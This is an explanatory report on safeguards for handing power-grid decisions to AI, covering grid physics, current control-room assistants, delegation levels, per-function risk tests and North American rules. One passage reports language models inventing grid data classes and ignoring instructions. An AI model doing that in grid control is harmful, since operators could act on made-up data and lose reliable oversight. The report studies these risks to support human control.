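# Safeguards before AI is given control of a power grid: procurement, testing, fail-safe design and rules

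## How a power grid is controlled, and where AI comes in

An electricity grid is the network of power stations, lines, transformers and switches that brings electric power to customers. The network stores almost no power, so at every moment generators must supply what customers use plus what is lost on the way. The grid operator is the organisation that keeps this balance in real time. Some grid operators run transmission networks, which move power over long distances at high voltage. Others run distribution networks, which carry it from there to homes and businesses. Their control-room staff, called operators, monitor and control the network through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that measure or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT.

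Software has sent commands to grid equipment for decades. Grid operators must now decide whether software that learned its behaviour from data may send them too. The answer should depend on the command and on how much time there is to correct a wrong one.

### Frequency, voltage and the N-1 rule

Most large generators are spinning machines, and all those on one interconnected grid turn in step. The current they produce alternates at a frequency of 50 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the machines give up some of their energy of motion and slow down; when customers draw less, they speed up. Frequency therefore shows how closely supply matches demand across the entire grid.

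Voltage, roughly the pressure that drives current through a line, can be too high in one town and too low in the next. Operators correct it locally with transformer settings, generators and devices such as capacitors. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, gives 5% either side of the nominal value as an example of a band that an AI model has to stay within. Too much voltage can be as dangerous as too little power, and it was central to the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

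A grid's operating limits are the bounds on its current, voltage and frequency. Current is limited because it heats a line, and a hot line sags towards the ground. Some of these limits change with the weather. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that grid operators have traditionally given each line one cautious rating, although it can carry more current in a cool wind and less in hot, still air.

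The grid must stay within its limits both now and after a contingency, which is the sudden loss of a line, generator or other element. Under the N-1 rule, it must survive any single credible contingency. For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) could together carry 2,000 MW, but if one failed the other would have to take the whole flow, so the safe transfer is 1,000 MW. The rule makes commands hard to judge by their results, because a switching action can break it while every meter in the control room still reads normal. The mistake shows only when the next line fails.

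### Four layers of control, by the time available

Protection is the fastest layer. Relays beside the equipment measure current and voltage. When they detect a fault, they open circuit breakers without operator approval, often within a tenth of a second.

Next comes automatic frequency response, which works in seconds. Speed governors on generators, and controllers on batteries, add power when frequency drops. A central program called automatic generation control then adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds to bring the frequency back to its nominal value. How fast all this has to happen follows from a short formula for the rate at which frequency falls just after a loss of generation:

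rate of fall = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

Here ΔP is the missing power in MW, f₀ is the nominal frequency in Hz, and S is the total rated capacity of the machines turning in step with the grid, in megavolt-amperes (for this purpose, the same as MW). H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the machines' kinetic energy could supply their full rated output, so the stored energy is H · S. This energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it, which is why the formula contains a 2.

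Suppose the shortfall is 10% of S, f₀ is 50 Hz and H is 4 seconds. The frequency then falls at 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second, so the grid loses 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, relays start to disconnect customers at 49 Hz to save the rest of the grid. No person can notice an alarm, understand it, choose a remedy and carry it out in 1.6 seconds.

The formula describes only the first moments, since governors and batteries soon slow the fall in frequency. But the time available to respond is shrinking in many places, because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless designed to. If H drops to 2 seconds, the same loss takes the grid to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. A person cannot approve each command that quickly, so controllers at this layer must act on their own and be proven to act correctly beforehand.

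Operators have minutes to make dispatch and switching decisions. Dispatch sets how much each power station produces, and switching opens or closes breakers to reroute the flow. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes two main tools that control-room operators rely on: a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which monitors and controls the equipment, and an energy management system, which computes the present state of the grid and its state after possible contingencies. Even with minutes available, software issues the routine commands. Every five minutes, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's transmission grid, recalculates the cheapest dispatch within the network's limits, and an Automated Dispatch System sends out the instructions (CAISO, *Resource Performance Expectations Refresher Training*, 2026). Operators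 add their own instructions, known as exceptional dispatch, when conditions call for it.

Unusual cases need a human operator. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki uses the psychologist Gary Klein's model of expert judgement to describe how operators respond. An operator sees alarms, recognises a similar past case, tests a response in a simulation and then issues the instruction.

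For scheduling, CAISO's software decides up to about five hours in advance which power stations to start, and other schedules run a day ahead. These decisions depend on forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Kroposki reports that Texas had a typical winter peak of 57 gigawatts (GW) and an extreme one of 67 GW, but the actual peak in the cold of February 2021 was 69 GW.

### What changes when the rule is learned

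Grids therefore already delegate many decisions to machines, and they delegate the fastest and most drastic ones most completely. Machines have acted on grids without human permission for several decades, so objecting to AI control on that ground would also mean objecting to existing automation. The label "AI" isn't what matters either, since it includes systems whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading their rules. Kroposki traces AI in energy systems back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were lists of such if-then rules.

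A learned model has no such list. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and engineers have to test the model to find out how it behaves under conditions unlike those examples. This is a worse problem for grids than for most industries, because dangerous conditions are rare and grid records are confidential. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists both extreme cases missing from the training data and confidentiality agreements on grid data as hurdles. He adds that a grid follows physical laws, not probable outcomes. Stewart and colleagues similarly warn that a generic model may ignore constraints such as the voltage band and recommend something the grid cannot safely do.

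A large neural network's mistakes are also harder to explain than a relay's. If a relay trips the wrong line, an engineer can look up its settings and find the error, but a large neural network usually has no single setting at fault. According to CSIS, a black box that supports decisions in real time is hard to verify before its output takes effect.

A model can also drift, losing accuracy as the grid comes to differ from its training data. Data centres are a current cause. Their demand follows computing jobs, as Stewart and colleagues point out, while traditional forecasts rely on weather and the time of day. The grid can also change much faster, because routine switching alters the layout of the network. Manuela Linke, who led a research project on AI in grids at the HTWG Konstanz university in Germany, told NS Energy that some algorithms need further training whenever that layout changes.

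Language models choose their words using probabilities, so they can answer the same question differently on different occasions unless the developer prevents it. They also make things up. At a 2026 meeting of power engineers in Montreal, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that they invent classes of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions, for instance by answering in the wrong query language. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, includes this account. Khuhro works for OATI, a company that sells AI to grid operators, and so has little reason to exaggerate the fault.

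Fixed rules are not always safer, because they rely on their designers' assumptions, which also become outdated. Choi and colleagues note that control-room software dates from a time when the grid relied on steady, controllable power stations, and that earlier versions did not model batteries.

### Forecasting models, learned controllers and AI agents

Stewart and colleagues sort AI in grid work by task, into detection, prediction, control and business uses. Sorting it by output is more helpful for working out who commands the grid.

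A forecasting model estimates things like tomorrow's demand, the wind at noon, or the chance that a transformer will fail. A person or a conventional program then decides what to do with the estimate. The model has no authority, but it can have a lot of influence, and that influence amounts to authority once somebody attaches a fixed rule to the estimate. Stewart and colleagues describe an example in fire detection near power lines, where a model's high-risk flag can trigger the disconnection of a line and leave customers without power.

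Learned controllers take in measurements and issue commands, such as a voltage setting or an order to a battery. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and keeps to those that score well. Researchers have studied this for automatic generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. A controller trained this way can be no better than its simulator. Stewart and colleagues recommend training on a digital twin, a simulation of the real network kept up to date with its measurements, but they also call good grid models "another current challenge".

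An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out. Its tools determine what it can affect. An agent with write access to a SCADA system can open or close a breaker, but one that can only search documents cannot, whatever errors it makes. Anderson's design, as Khuhro describes it, falls between these two. The agent looks for overloaded lines, calls a conventional program to compute the flows, and re-runs the contingency analysis on the action it plans to recommend.

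### Systems that advise

Use of AI in daily grid operation is still limited. CSIS cites surveys by the International Energy Agency in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. For critical decisions, they preferred software in an advisory role, which is the role the control-room assistants of 2026 have.

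Grid operators need help. According to Kroposki, ordinary bad weather can set off 1,000 alarms an hour. Choi and colleagues counted 1,926 pages of reliability standards that American operators must follow, not including regional or company manuals. In North America, declared energy emergencies of the most serious level rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023.

eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues presented in May 2024, is a research project of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. A language model reads the procedures and suggests actions, a digital twin simulates them, and the operator gets a recommendation. A person makes the final decision because eGridGPT bears no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The reported test covered only a small part of this process. A small language model matched equipment names in the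 real-time grid model with those in the planning model, and a simulation on the converted model closely reproduced the flows and frequency of a known event. This is useful clerical work, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the system's advice in an emergency.

Choi reported that by June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard, SEA-IT, which runs on a model installed on the premises. An illustration in Kroposki's slides shows where the project may go next. In it, the assistant finds overloaded lines and falling frequency, and asks the operator to answer yes or no to a redispatch of generation. If a yes sent the command to the live grid, the assistant would be acting on approval, which is a higher delegation level than advice. Kroposki doesn't say whether it would, but he lists automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. Operators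 most want help in emergencies, but those are also the situations with the least training data and the least time to refuse a bad suggestion.

Genie is probably the assistant furthest into real use. OATI built it with CAISO to review outage requests, the notices that a line or power station will be out of service. In 2025 it was a pilot. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, wrote for CAISO that its suggestions would stay advisory and that operators would keep the final decision. Khuhro describes it in 2026 as live in production. CAISO receives about 700 new requests a day across its western reliability area, and analysts spend about 40 hours in total reviewing them. Each night, Genie goes through more than 500 of them in under eight minutes and flags anomalies for the reviewers. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management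 pilot* reported that Genie is made up of several agents and that OATI expects to have hundreds eventually. The agents write reports, answer questions and raise alerts, but do not switch any grid equipment.

Khuhro's figures come from a vendor and measure time saved. He does not say how many conflicts Genie missed. A grid operator would want that number first, because an outage approved by mistake can leave the network unable to withstand the next fault.

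Other assistants do less. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, offers aLLarMa, which sorts alarms and answers plain-English questions about them (EPRI, 2026). National Grid's in-house GridGPT helps employees with data analysis, document summaries and operational research, according to Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid's GridGPT* (2026).

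### The Genesis Mission's grid projects

The largest new public programme in the field is the Genesis Mission, which the US government set up in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy announced the first selection, of nearly 300 projects, on 22 July 2026 (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297, by its count (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the projects are unrelated to grids. Among those that are related, Larson (2026) mentions tools for grid operations, connection studies and real-time support for operators in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

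The best-documented example is GridFM, a planning tool for which the department gave a team led by Brookhaven National Laboratory $14.2 million over three years on 1 September. GridFM is a foundation model of the grid, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The project aims to simulate, in 24 hours, a billion scenarios for adding new loads, or about 11,600 a second (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, 2026). Such speed would be useful because the number of cases to check grows quickly. Applying the N-1 rule to a network of 10,000 elements means checking 10,000 single failures, and checking pairs of failures as well would add nearly 50 million cases. Each new data centre or change in the weather multiplies the total.

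GridFM is trained on voltages, power flows and frequencies rather than text, and it learns to predict directly what a physics program would calculate step by step. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, project leader Hendrik Hamann claims speed-ups of up to 1,000-fold for GridSearch, a tool that screens thousands of possible connection points for large new loads. This is a low-risk first use, because engineers can check the shortlisted sites with slower methods before anyone builds. Utilities and grid operators including Con Edison and New York's system operator are taking part, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*.

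Arizona State University won a first-round award for another planning tool, which will assess thousands of scenarios of demand, new technology and extreme weather, according to T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*. Neither project sends commands to a grid.

### Systems that issue commands

Some learned software issues commands, mostly at the edge of the grid rather than in transmission control rooms. The clearest examples control customers' equipment. Stewart and colleagues list commercial products available as of July 2025, including Kraken and AutoGrid Flex, that use AI to dispatch batteries and other small resources or to control household devices during peak demand.

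AI controllers for the distribution network itself are less advanced than the word "pilot" suggests. In southern Germany, the utility Stadtwerk am See worked with HTWG Konstanz and two solar research institutes on prototypes for low-voltage lines, which would flatten peaks and, if necessary, cut back solar generation. They used measurements from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen, but the success that the utility's head of grid operation reported to NS Energy, in an article published before May 2025, was in simulation. He and Linke say the obstacle is that many German distribution companies have too few measuring devices to know the state of their own lines, which leaves a controller without the data it needs.

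Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana's system as a success of closed-loop operation, in which software acts on its own results. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. However, their description leaves the AI's role somewhat unclear. They write in one sentence that it predicts which transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them, and in another that the system reroutes power automatically. Utilities have long had fixed-rule programs for rerouting, and the figures alone are not enough to tell whether one of those programs or a learned model chose the switching. The white paper's table of products also lists one product for autonomous control, in which AI changes protection settings in real time. The table cites the developer's website and reports no installation. Stewart and colleagues say the industry is still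 cautious about fully autonomous optimisation of the grid.

An AI model that controls many small devices at the edge of the grid can cause a large disturbance, even though a wrong command to any one of them hardly matters. If it sends the same wrong command to 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, the grid has to absorb a swing of 1 gigawatt, as much as the sudden loss of a large power station.

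## Deciding which grid decisions to hand over

The grid operator has to decide how much authority to give the AI for each function separately, and record those decisions in writing. A single decision for the whole grid would not be sensible, because its functions differ too much. Forecasting tomorrow's demand and restarting the network after a blackout, for example, have little in common except that the same control room handles both.

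An AI system's ability only partly determines which grid decisions to hand over to it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, distinguishes what an AI agent can do from what its owner allows it to do. The agent's capability sets the highest level of permission it can be given. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system. ExxonMobil deliberately gave one of its own data-engineering agents less permission than its abilities would have allowed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The distinction matters to a grid operator because a supplier's demonstration shows what the system can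 do, but the damage from a wrong command depends on the grid.

### Four delegation levels

The easiest way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

- Advice: the AI system recommends an action but has no means of carrying it out. If the operator does nothing, nothing happens.
- Action on approval: the system prepares a complete command and sends it once an operator agrees. If nobody answers, the command lapses.
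- Supervised action within fixed limits: the system sends commands itself, inside limits that people set and it cannot change. An operator watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, the command takes effect.
- Unsupervised action within fixed limits: the system sends commands inside such limits and nobody has the job of watching. Staff review the records afterwards.

The largest step is from approval to supervised action, because the system no longer waits for the operator's approval and acts unless the operator intervenes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make the same distinction between a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision, and a human "on the loop", who can only override. They also describe a human "in command", who sets the goals, limits and escalation thresholds. On a grid, somebody has to set these at every level, so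 this role works better as a precondition than as a separate level.

A function's level of automation can change with conditions on the grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) includes full AI control among its options, but only if the system can fall back to lower levels of automation when something fails. A redispatch system might act under supervision in normal conditions but only give advice after a storm has taken out two lines. The grid operator should decide in advance what triggers the change, because it returns work to control room staff when they are busiest.

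### Four tests for each function

Whether to hand over a grid decision depends partly on the worst credible consequence. This is the harm that would result if the system sent the most harmful command its limits allow to every device it controls, at the worst moment. It includes how many customers would lose power and whether anyone could be hurt. The system's average performance doesn't measure this risk.

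**The time left to intervene** is the time between a wrong command and the harm it does, less the time a person needs to notice, understand and act. It is easy to confuse with the deadline for the decision itself. When frequency is collapsing, the short deadline is a reason to automate, but the short time for correcting a mistake is a reason for caution. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards ensure safety. The need for speed justifies automation, but it doesn't justify using a learned model where a relay with a fixed setting does the job.

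**Whether the action can be undone.** Reversing a command is often easier than reversing its effect. A breaker can be reclosed in seconds, but that won't repair a burnt-out transformer. Many grid commands fall somewhere between a change to stored program code, which Zheng and colleagues count as reversible, and a control command to an industrial chemical process, which they count as irreversible.

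**One criterion is whether the decision's safety can be checked independently.** A person or program that does not rely on the AI's own model has to check the command before it takes effect. A power-flow calculation qualifies. A second AI model is a poor substitute because it often has the same data and blind spots, as *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) warns in discussing hospitals.

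One rule can combine the tests. Every function starts at advice. It can rise to action on approval if a sound independent check exists and the operator has time to read the result. Supervised action also requires that the grid would survive the worst command within the limits, and that an operator could correct it before it did lasting harm. For unsupervised action, the worst command within the limits must be tolerable even if nobody notices it for hours. A decision that cannot wait for approval and does not qualify for supervised action should stay with conventional automation.

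### Seven functions, worked through

The table applies this rule to seven functions as an illustration, not a standard. A grid operator with different equipment could arrive at different levels.

| Function | Worst credible consequence | Time left to intervene | Can it be undone? | Independent check | Delegation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | Too few power stations running at the peak | Hours | Yes, while there is time to start more stations | Partial: a conventional forecast | Supervised action |
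| Alarm sorting | Operators overlook a developing fault | Minutes | Yes, if the full list stays on screen | Partial: a fixed list of critical alarms | Supervised action |
| Switching advice | A line goes live while a crew is working on it, or the next failure starts a cascade | None for the crew | The switching, yes; an injury, no | Partial: contingency analysis does not cover crews | Advice |
| Local voltage control | Damaged appliances in one neighbourhood | Minutes | The setting, yes; the damage, no | Good: measured voltage | Unsupervised action |
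| Redispatch within a band | An overloaded line, or reserves used up | Minutes | Yes, as fast as power stations can change output | Good: power flow and contingency analysis | Supervised action |
| Load shedding | A hospital or a whole district loses power needlessly | None once the breakers open | Supply returns, but the harm remains | Good: protected customers and total MW | Action on approval |
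| Restoration after a blackout | The rebuilt part of the grid collapses again | Seconds after each step | Only by starting again | Weak | Advice |

Scheduling software acts on load forecasts, so an AI that produces them affects how the grid runs even though it issues no commands. Operators have hours to correct most errors. A reasonable limit is to have a person review the AI's forecast whenever it differs from a conventional one by more than a few percent. This check catches errors that only the AI makes, but it would not have caught the forecasting error in Texas in February 2021, when demand exceeded even the extreme forecast.

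Alarm sorting is riskier than it looks. Operators can hardly supervise what the software has ranked low, and in bad weather they will not have time to read that far down the list. Safety therefore depends mostly on limits on the software. It may group and rank alarms but never delete one, and it must always show alarms on a fixed critical list at the top. An unusual alarm missing from that list could still be ranked too low for operators to notice.

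Switching advice does not qualify for action on approval, because contingency analysis is an incomplete check. It covers flows and voltages, but the information that a crew is working on the line may exist only in a work permit or a phone call. A grid operator could reconsider if it puts every permit into a form that the checking program can read.

Local voltage control qualifies for the highest level because conventional devices can contain the AI's mistakes. For example, a neighbourhood line might be 2% above its nominal voltage, with an allowed band of 5% either way. Each step of the transformer setting changes the voltage by 1.25%, and the AI may move one step every ten minutes. Two wrong steps would bring the line to 4.5% above nominal, and a plain voltage relay would block the next. Even if the fault went unnoticed all day, customers would still receive a legal voltage. If the same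 model runs on 500 such lines, however, the worst case is no longer local, and the whole fleet needs supervision.

For redispatch, the width of the band matters more than the quality of the AI. Suppose the system may change the output of each of 30 power stations by up to 20 MW. If it changes all of them by the full amount in the wrong direction, the error is 600 MW. A grid that holds 1,000 MW of reserve against the loss of its largest generator would survive this, but with only 400 MW left to cover a generator failure. The grid operator must either narrow the band or buy more reserve, and the business case should include the cost of that reserve.

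Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. Its fastest form should stay with the existing relays, which are simple and already work. The table rates the slower form, in which operators order a certain reduction and somebody has to choose which districts to disconnect. Software can assemble the list and open dozens of breakers far faster than a person can, but a named person still needs to make the decision to cut people off. If that person hesitates too long, the relays remain as a backstop.

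Restoration gets the lowest level, even though operators may have minutes to think at each stage, because measurements are missing, models built for an intact network fit badly, and there are few real cases to learn from. Sharma and Pursiainen would let the system restore service once a person approves, which seems right for a single faulted line with good measurements. A blackout of the whole grid is closer to what they call crisis management, where people stay in command.

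### The case for delegating

Wind and solar power make grid operators' work less predictable, and operators have a growing number of devices to control. CSIS describes virtual power plants, which combine solar panels, car chargers, thermostats and batteries so that a grid operator can dispatch them like a power station. The US Department of Energy projects that they could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. No control room could instruct a million thermostats individually. Delay also costs money. CSIS puts the cost of congestion on American transmission lines at over $20 billion a year, because operators must run expensive power stations when cheap power cannot get through.

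Human operators make mistakes too. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and information overload narrow people's attention in a crisis and make them misjudge more often. A fair test compares the AI with real operators, who may be tired and working at four in the morning.

These are good arguments, but they support automation more than they support AI. CSIS claims that only recent advances in AI can unlock the coordination of so many devices. That seems too strong, since utilities have switched water heaters in bulk with fixed signals for decades. AI probably matches each household's habits better, which improves comfort and efficiency. Much of the other benefit doesn't require giving AI control. Better forecasts of wind, sun and line capacity save money even if the existing dispatch software makes every decision. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white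 paper from the Texas grid operator, presents real-time machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for operators.

### The case against

The most serious objection to handing over grid decisions is that rare events, such as cascading failures, often fall outside a model's training data. Sharma and Pursiainen write that a system facing something new may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response, or behave erratically. A grid operator can plan for a system that stops, but it is much harder to plan for one that shows no uncertainty as it keeps issuing commands suited to a different emergency.

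The objection is stronger when operators cannot see why the AI issued a command. After a bad command, the operator has minutes to decide whether the AI misread one sensor or has been wrong all morning. If nobody can tell, the safe course is to switch the AI off everywhere, which may itself disturb the grid.

A grid is less reliable when its control systems can fail for the same reason at the same time. Suppose two neighbouring control rooms each use an AI system that goes badly wrong in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems go wrong in the same hour only once in a million hours. If both rooms bought the same model and the same weather triggers the same flaw, both go wrong together once in 1,000 hours. The N-1 rule covers the loss of only one element at a time, so it does not cover a common flaw, which can remove many at once.

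Delegation may also weaken the skills operators need to take over. Partly for this reason, *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) places its proposed assistant nearest the semi-automatic grade on an automation scale from other industries, which runs from manual to unattended operation.

The best reason to decide function by function is that each of these objections applies more to some functions than to others. They apply strongly to restoration, which is rare, opaque and system-wide, but barely to a voltage controller behind a relay, unless one supplier's model runs everywhere.

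### Does faster control need deterministic decisions?

Dai and colleagues offer a more general answer, "assured autonomy", arguing that a system needs more formal structure as it gains freedom to act. A grid's limits on flow and voltage are hard constraints. A generative model, such as a language model, produces outputs that resemble its training data, and nothing in that process enforces those constraints. People can repair bad outputs when there is time, but faster control leaves no time for this. They conclude that faster grid control needs decisions that are deterministic, certifiable and "constraint-preserving by construction".

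Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. The method they favour is a flow-based model, which draws one random starting point X and then moves it along a path fixed by an equation:

dX/dt = v(X, t)

Here v is a learned rule that gives the direction and speed of movement at each time t. All the randomness is in the starting point, so an engineer can replay any output exactly. They combine this with a worst-case test:

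minimise over θ the maximum over P of E[C(θ, x)]

The designer judges each decision rule θ by its expected cost C under whichever plausible pattern P of weather, demand and failures x makes that cost highest, then chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case cost. Grid operators already think this way when they apply the N-1 rule.

The argument conflates determinism with keeping the grid within its limits. A relay with a wrong setting is deterministic, but it trips the wrong line every time. Dai and colleagues concede that determinism does not guarantee safety and can spread a mistaken specification faster. Conversely, a program that proposes commands at random cannot breach a limit if a correct filter blocks every unsafe command. Enforcing the limits protects the grid, while determinism has the secondary benefit of helping engineers repeat tests and reconstruct accidents.

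Dai and colleagues' proposal for grids is also more limited than the slogan suggests. The flow-based model generates scenarios, such as combinations of storms and outages, that planners use to choose reserves and dispatch. It doesn't issue the commands, so its determinism doesn't show whether the controller is safe. The adversary can also search only the scenarios that engineers allow. If they had capped those at the extreme winter forecast for Texas, the search would have missed the demand of February 2021. The paper is conceptual, and Dai and colleagues say they are not claiming that flow-based models perform better in practice.

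If a function is too fast for human approval, its limits must be built in and tested under adverse grid conditions before it starts operating. A conventional controller can often meet that standard more cheaply than a generative model.

### What nine security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from seven countries and include the American NSA and FBI and the national cyber security centres of Britain and Canada. Their advice is voluntary.

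Before choosing a product, owners should ask whether an established tool already meets their need and whether they have the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system. They should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. The agencies give a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and false alarms must be rare. Setting such targets before buying is sensible, but the only risk named in the example is replacing equipment too early, and a missed failure would usually be worse. The system also gives no commands, so a grid operator considering automatic redispatch would need a much more demanding analysis.

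The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, but do not forbid it. They are concerned that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may be too slow for the strict timing some equipment needs. Of the functions in the table above that command equipment directly, switching, load shedding and restoration keep a human in the loop. Redispatch and local voltage control rely on a narrow band and a voltage relay instead of an operator's approval.

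The agencies' strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property.

### Does the rule hold when other software checks every command?

Many of the grid agents that researchers have built combine a language model with conventional engineering programs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which the language model interprets a request and picks the tools, while the conventional programs compute the power flows. One of these systems, Grid-Agent, proposes remedies for overloads and voltage violations, tries them in an isolated simulation and rolls back those that fail. If a command gate, a separate program that can block any command, is placed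 between such an agent and the grid, one could argue that the gate makes all the safety decisions and the agent only chooses among commands that the gate would accept.

For a single wrong command this is convincing. It fails in at least three other situations.

A gate that blocks bad commands cannot supply one the AI fails to issue. During a frequency collapse, a late command can also be as harmful as a wrong one. Al-Refai and colleagues report that GAIA, a language model for grid dispatch, showed weaknesses in rare events, where even correct recommendations could come late or with too little urgency.

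Commands that each pass a check can also combine to leave the grid in an unacceptable state. Imagine a battery that can deliver 100 MW for two hours. Every five minutes, an agent orders it to discharge at full power, and each order passes a check of flows and voltages. After 24 orders the battery is empty, just as the evening peak begins. To catch this, the gate would have to project the grid's state hours ahead, which would make it a planning system and much harder to verify.

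Finally, the gate may not be independent of the agent. If both use the same outdated map of the network, the gate can approve a dangerous command. It can also do so if the agent chooses which contingencies the gate tests. Al-Refai and colleagues find that most evaluations use standard test networks and curated tasks, which do not fully cover stale network data, corrupted measurements or cascading failures. They describe a gap between checking that an action is feasible and assuring that the system stays safe. They also want designers to separate the privileges to advise, to supervise and to operate equipment.

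So the agencies' rule should apply wherever inaction is dangerous or the order of commands matters, as in load shedding and restoration. It could be relaxed for redispatch within a narrow band, if the band limits the cumulative change as well as each step and the ordinary dispatch program keeps running whenever the agent sends no command. Even then, the agencies' first piece of advice may be enough to rule out a language model, since conventional software such as California's already handles routine dispatch and there would have to be evidence that a language model adds something.

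## Which laws and standards already apply

The main grid rules in force in North America and the European Union in December 2026 bind the grid operator, whatever software it uses. They cover the state of the network, the people in the control room and the security of the computers. None of them sets a test that an AI system must pass before it may send commands to a network. The EU's AI Act will add duties specific to AI, but only from 2 December 2027, and many systems that control a grid may fall outside them.

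### How a NERC standard becomes binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes reliability standards for the grid. These standards have the force of law in the United States under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

The law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to develop the standards, and FERC chose NERC. NERC drafts a standard, the industry votes on it, and NERC files it with FERC. In Order No. 919, the most recent large example, FERC (2026) approved 11 standards after finding them "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Both NERC, under FERC's supervision, and FERC itself can enforce approved standards, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day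 for each violation. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. Canadian provinces make NERC standards binding through their own laws.

The duties fall on companies registered with NERC, such as grid operators and power station owners. Software suppliers are not normally registered. If an AI system's command breaks a standard, the grid operator is responsible and cannot use the AI's role as a defence.

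Section 215 covers only the bulk power system, which broadly means equipment at 100,000 volts and above, and leaves local distribution to the states. This limit matters for AI because most of the machine-learning software that already issues commands works at the edge of the grid. The home batteries in the earlier example could together disturb the bulk power system, but section 215 does not cover the local lines they connect to.

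### Cyber security, change control and suppliers

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with computer security. They don't mention AI, but they can apply to it because they cover programmable devices in general. A device usually counts if its failure or misuse would harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes of when it should have acted. An AI system that opens breakers or redispatches power stations would meet that test. One that drafts next week's outage schedule probably would not, even if a mistake in the schedule could be very harmful.

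The grid operator sorts its systems into high, medium and low impact, and has more duties for those with higher impact. The operator has to control physical and electronic access, train staff, install security patches, report attacks and plan for recovery. These measures make it harder for an intruder to take over an AI system, but they don't show whether the system gives good commands when nobody has tampered with it.

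Under the change-control rules in CIP-010, the grid operator of a high- or medium-impact system must keep a record of the installed software, authorise each change and check that it hasn't weakened the security controls. For high-impact systems, the operator must first try the change in a test environment, where technically feasible. The standard dates from a time when a change meant a new program version or a patch. Retraining a neural network may replace only a file of numbers and leave the program code untouched, yet the system may behave quite differently afterwards. Whether that file counts as software is open to argument. A careful grid operator would treat it as software, but CIP-010 would still only require a test of the change's effect on security, not its effect on switching decisions.

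CIP-013 requires grid operators to have a written plan for assessing the cyber security risks of what they buy for high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover topics including how the supplier will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how it connects remotely, and how the buyer can verify that the software is genuine. Verification confirms that an AI model is the one the supplier meant to deliver, but the plan need not cover the model's training data or the conditions in which it fails. The standard also does not cover the contract terms themselves.

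### What FERC changed in March 2026

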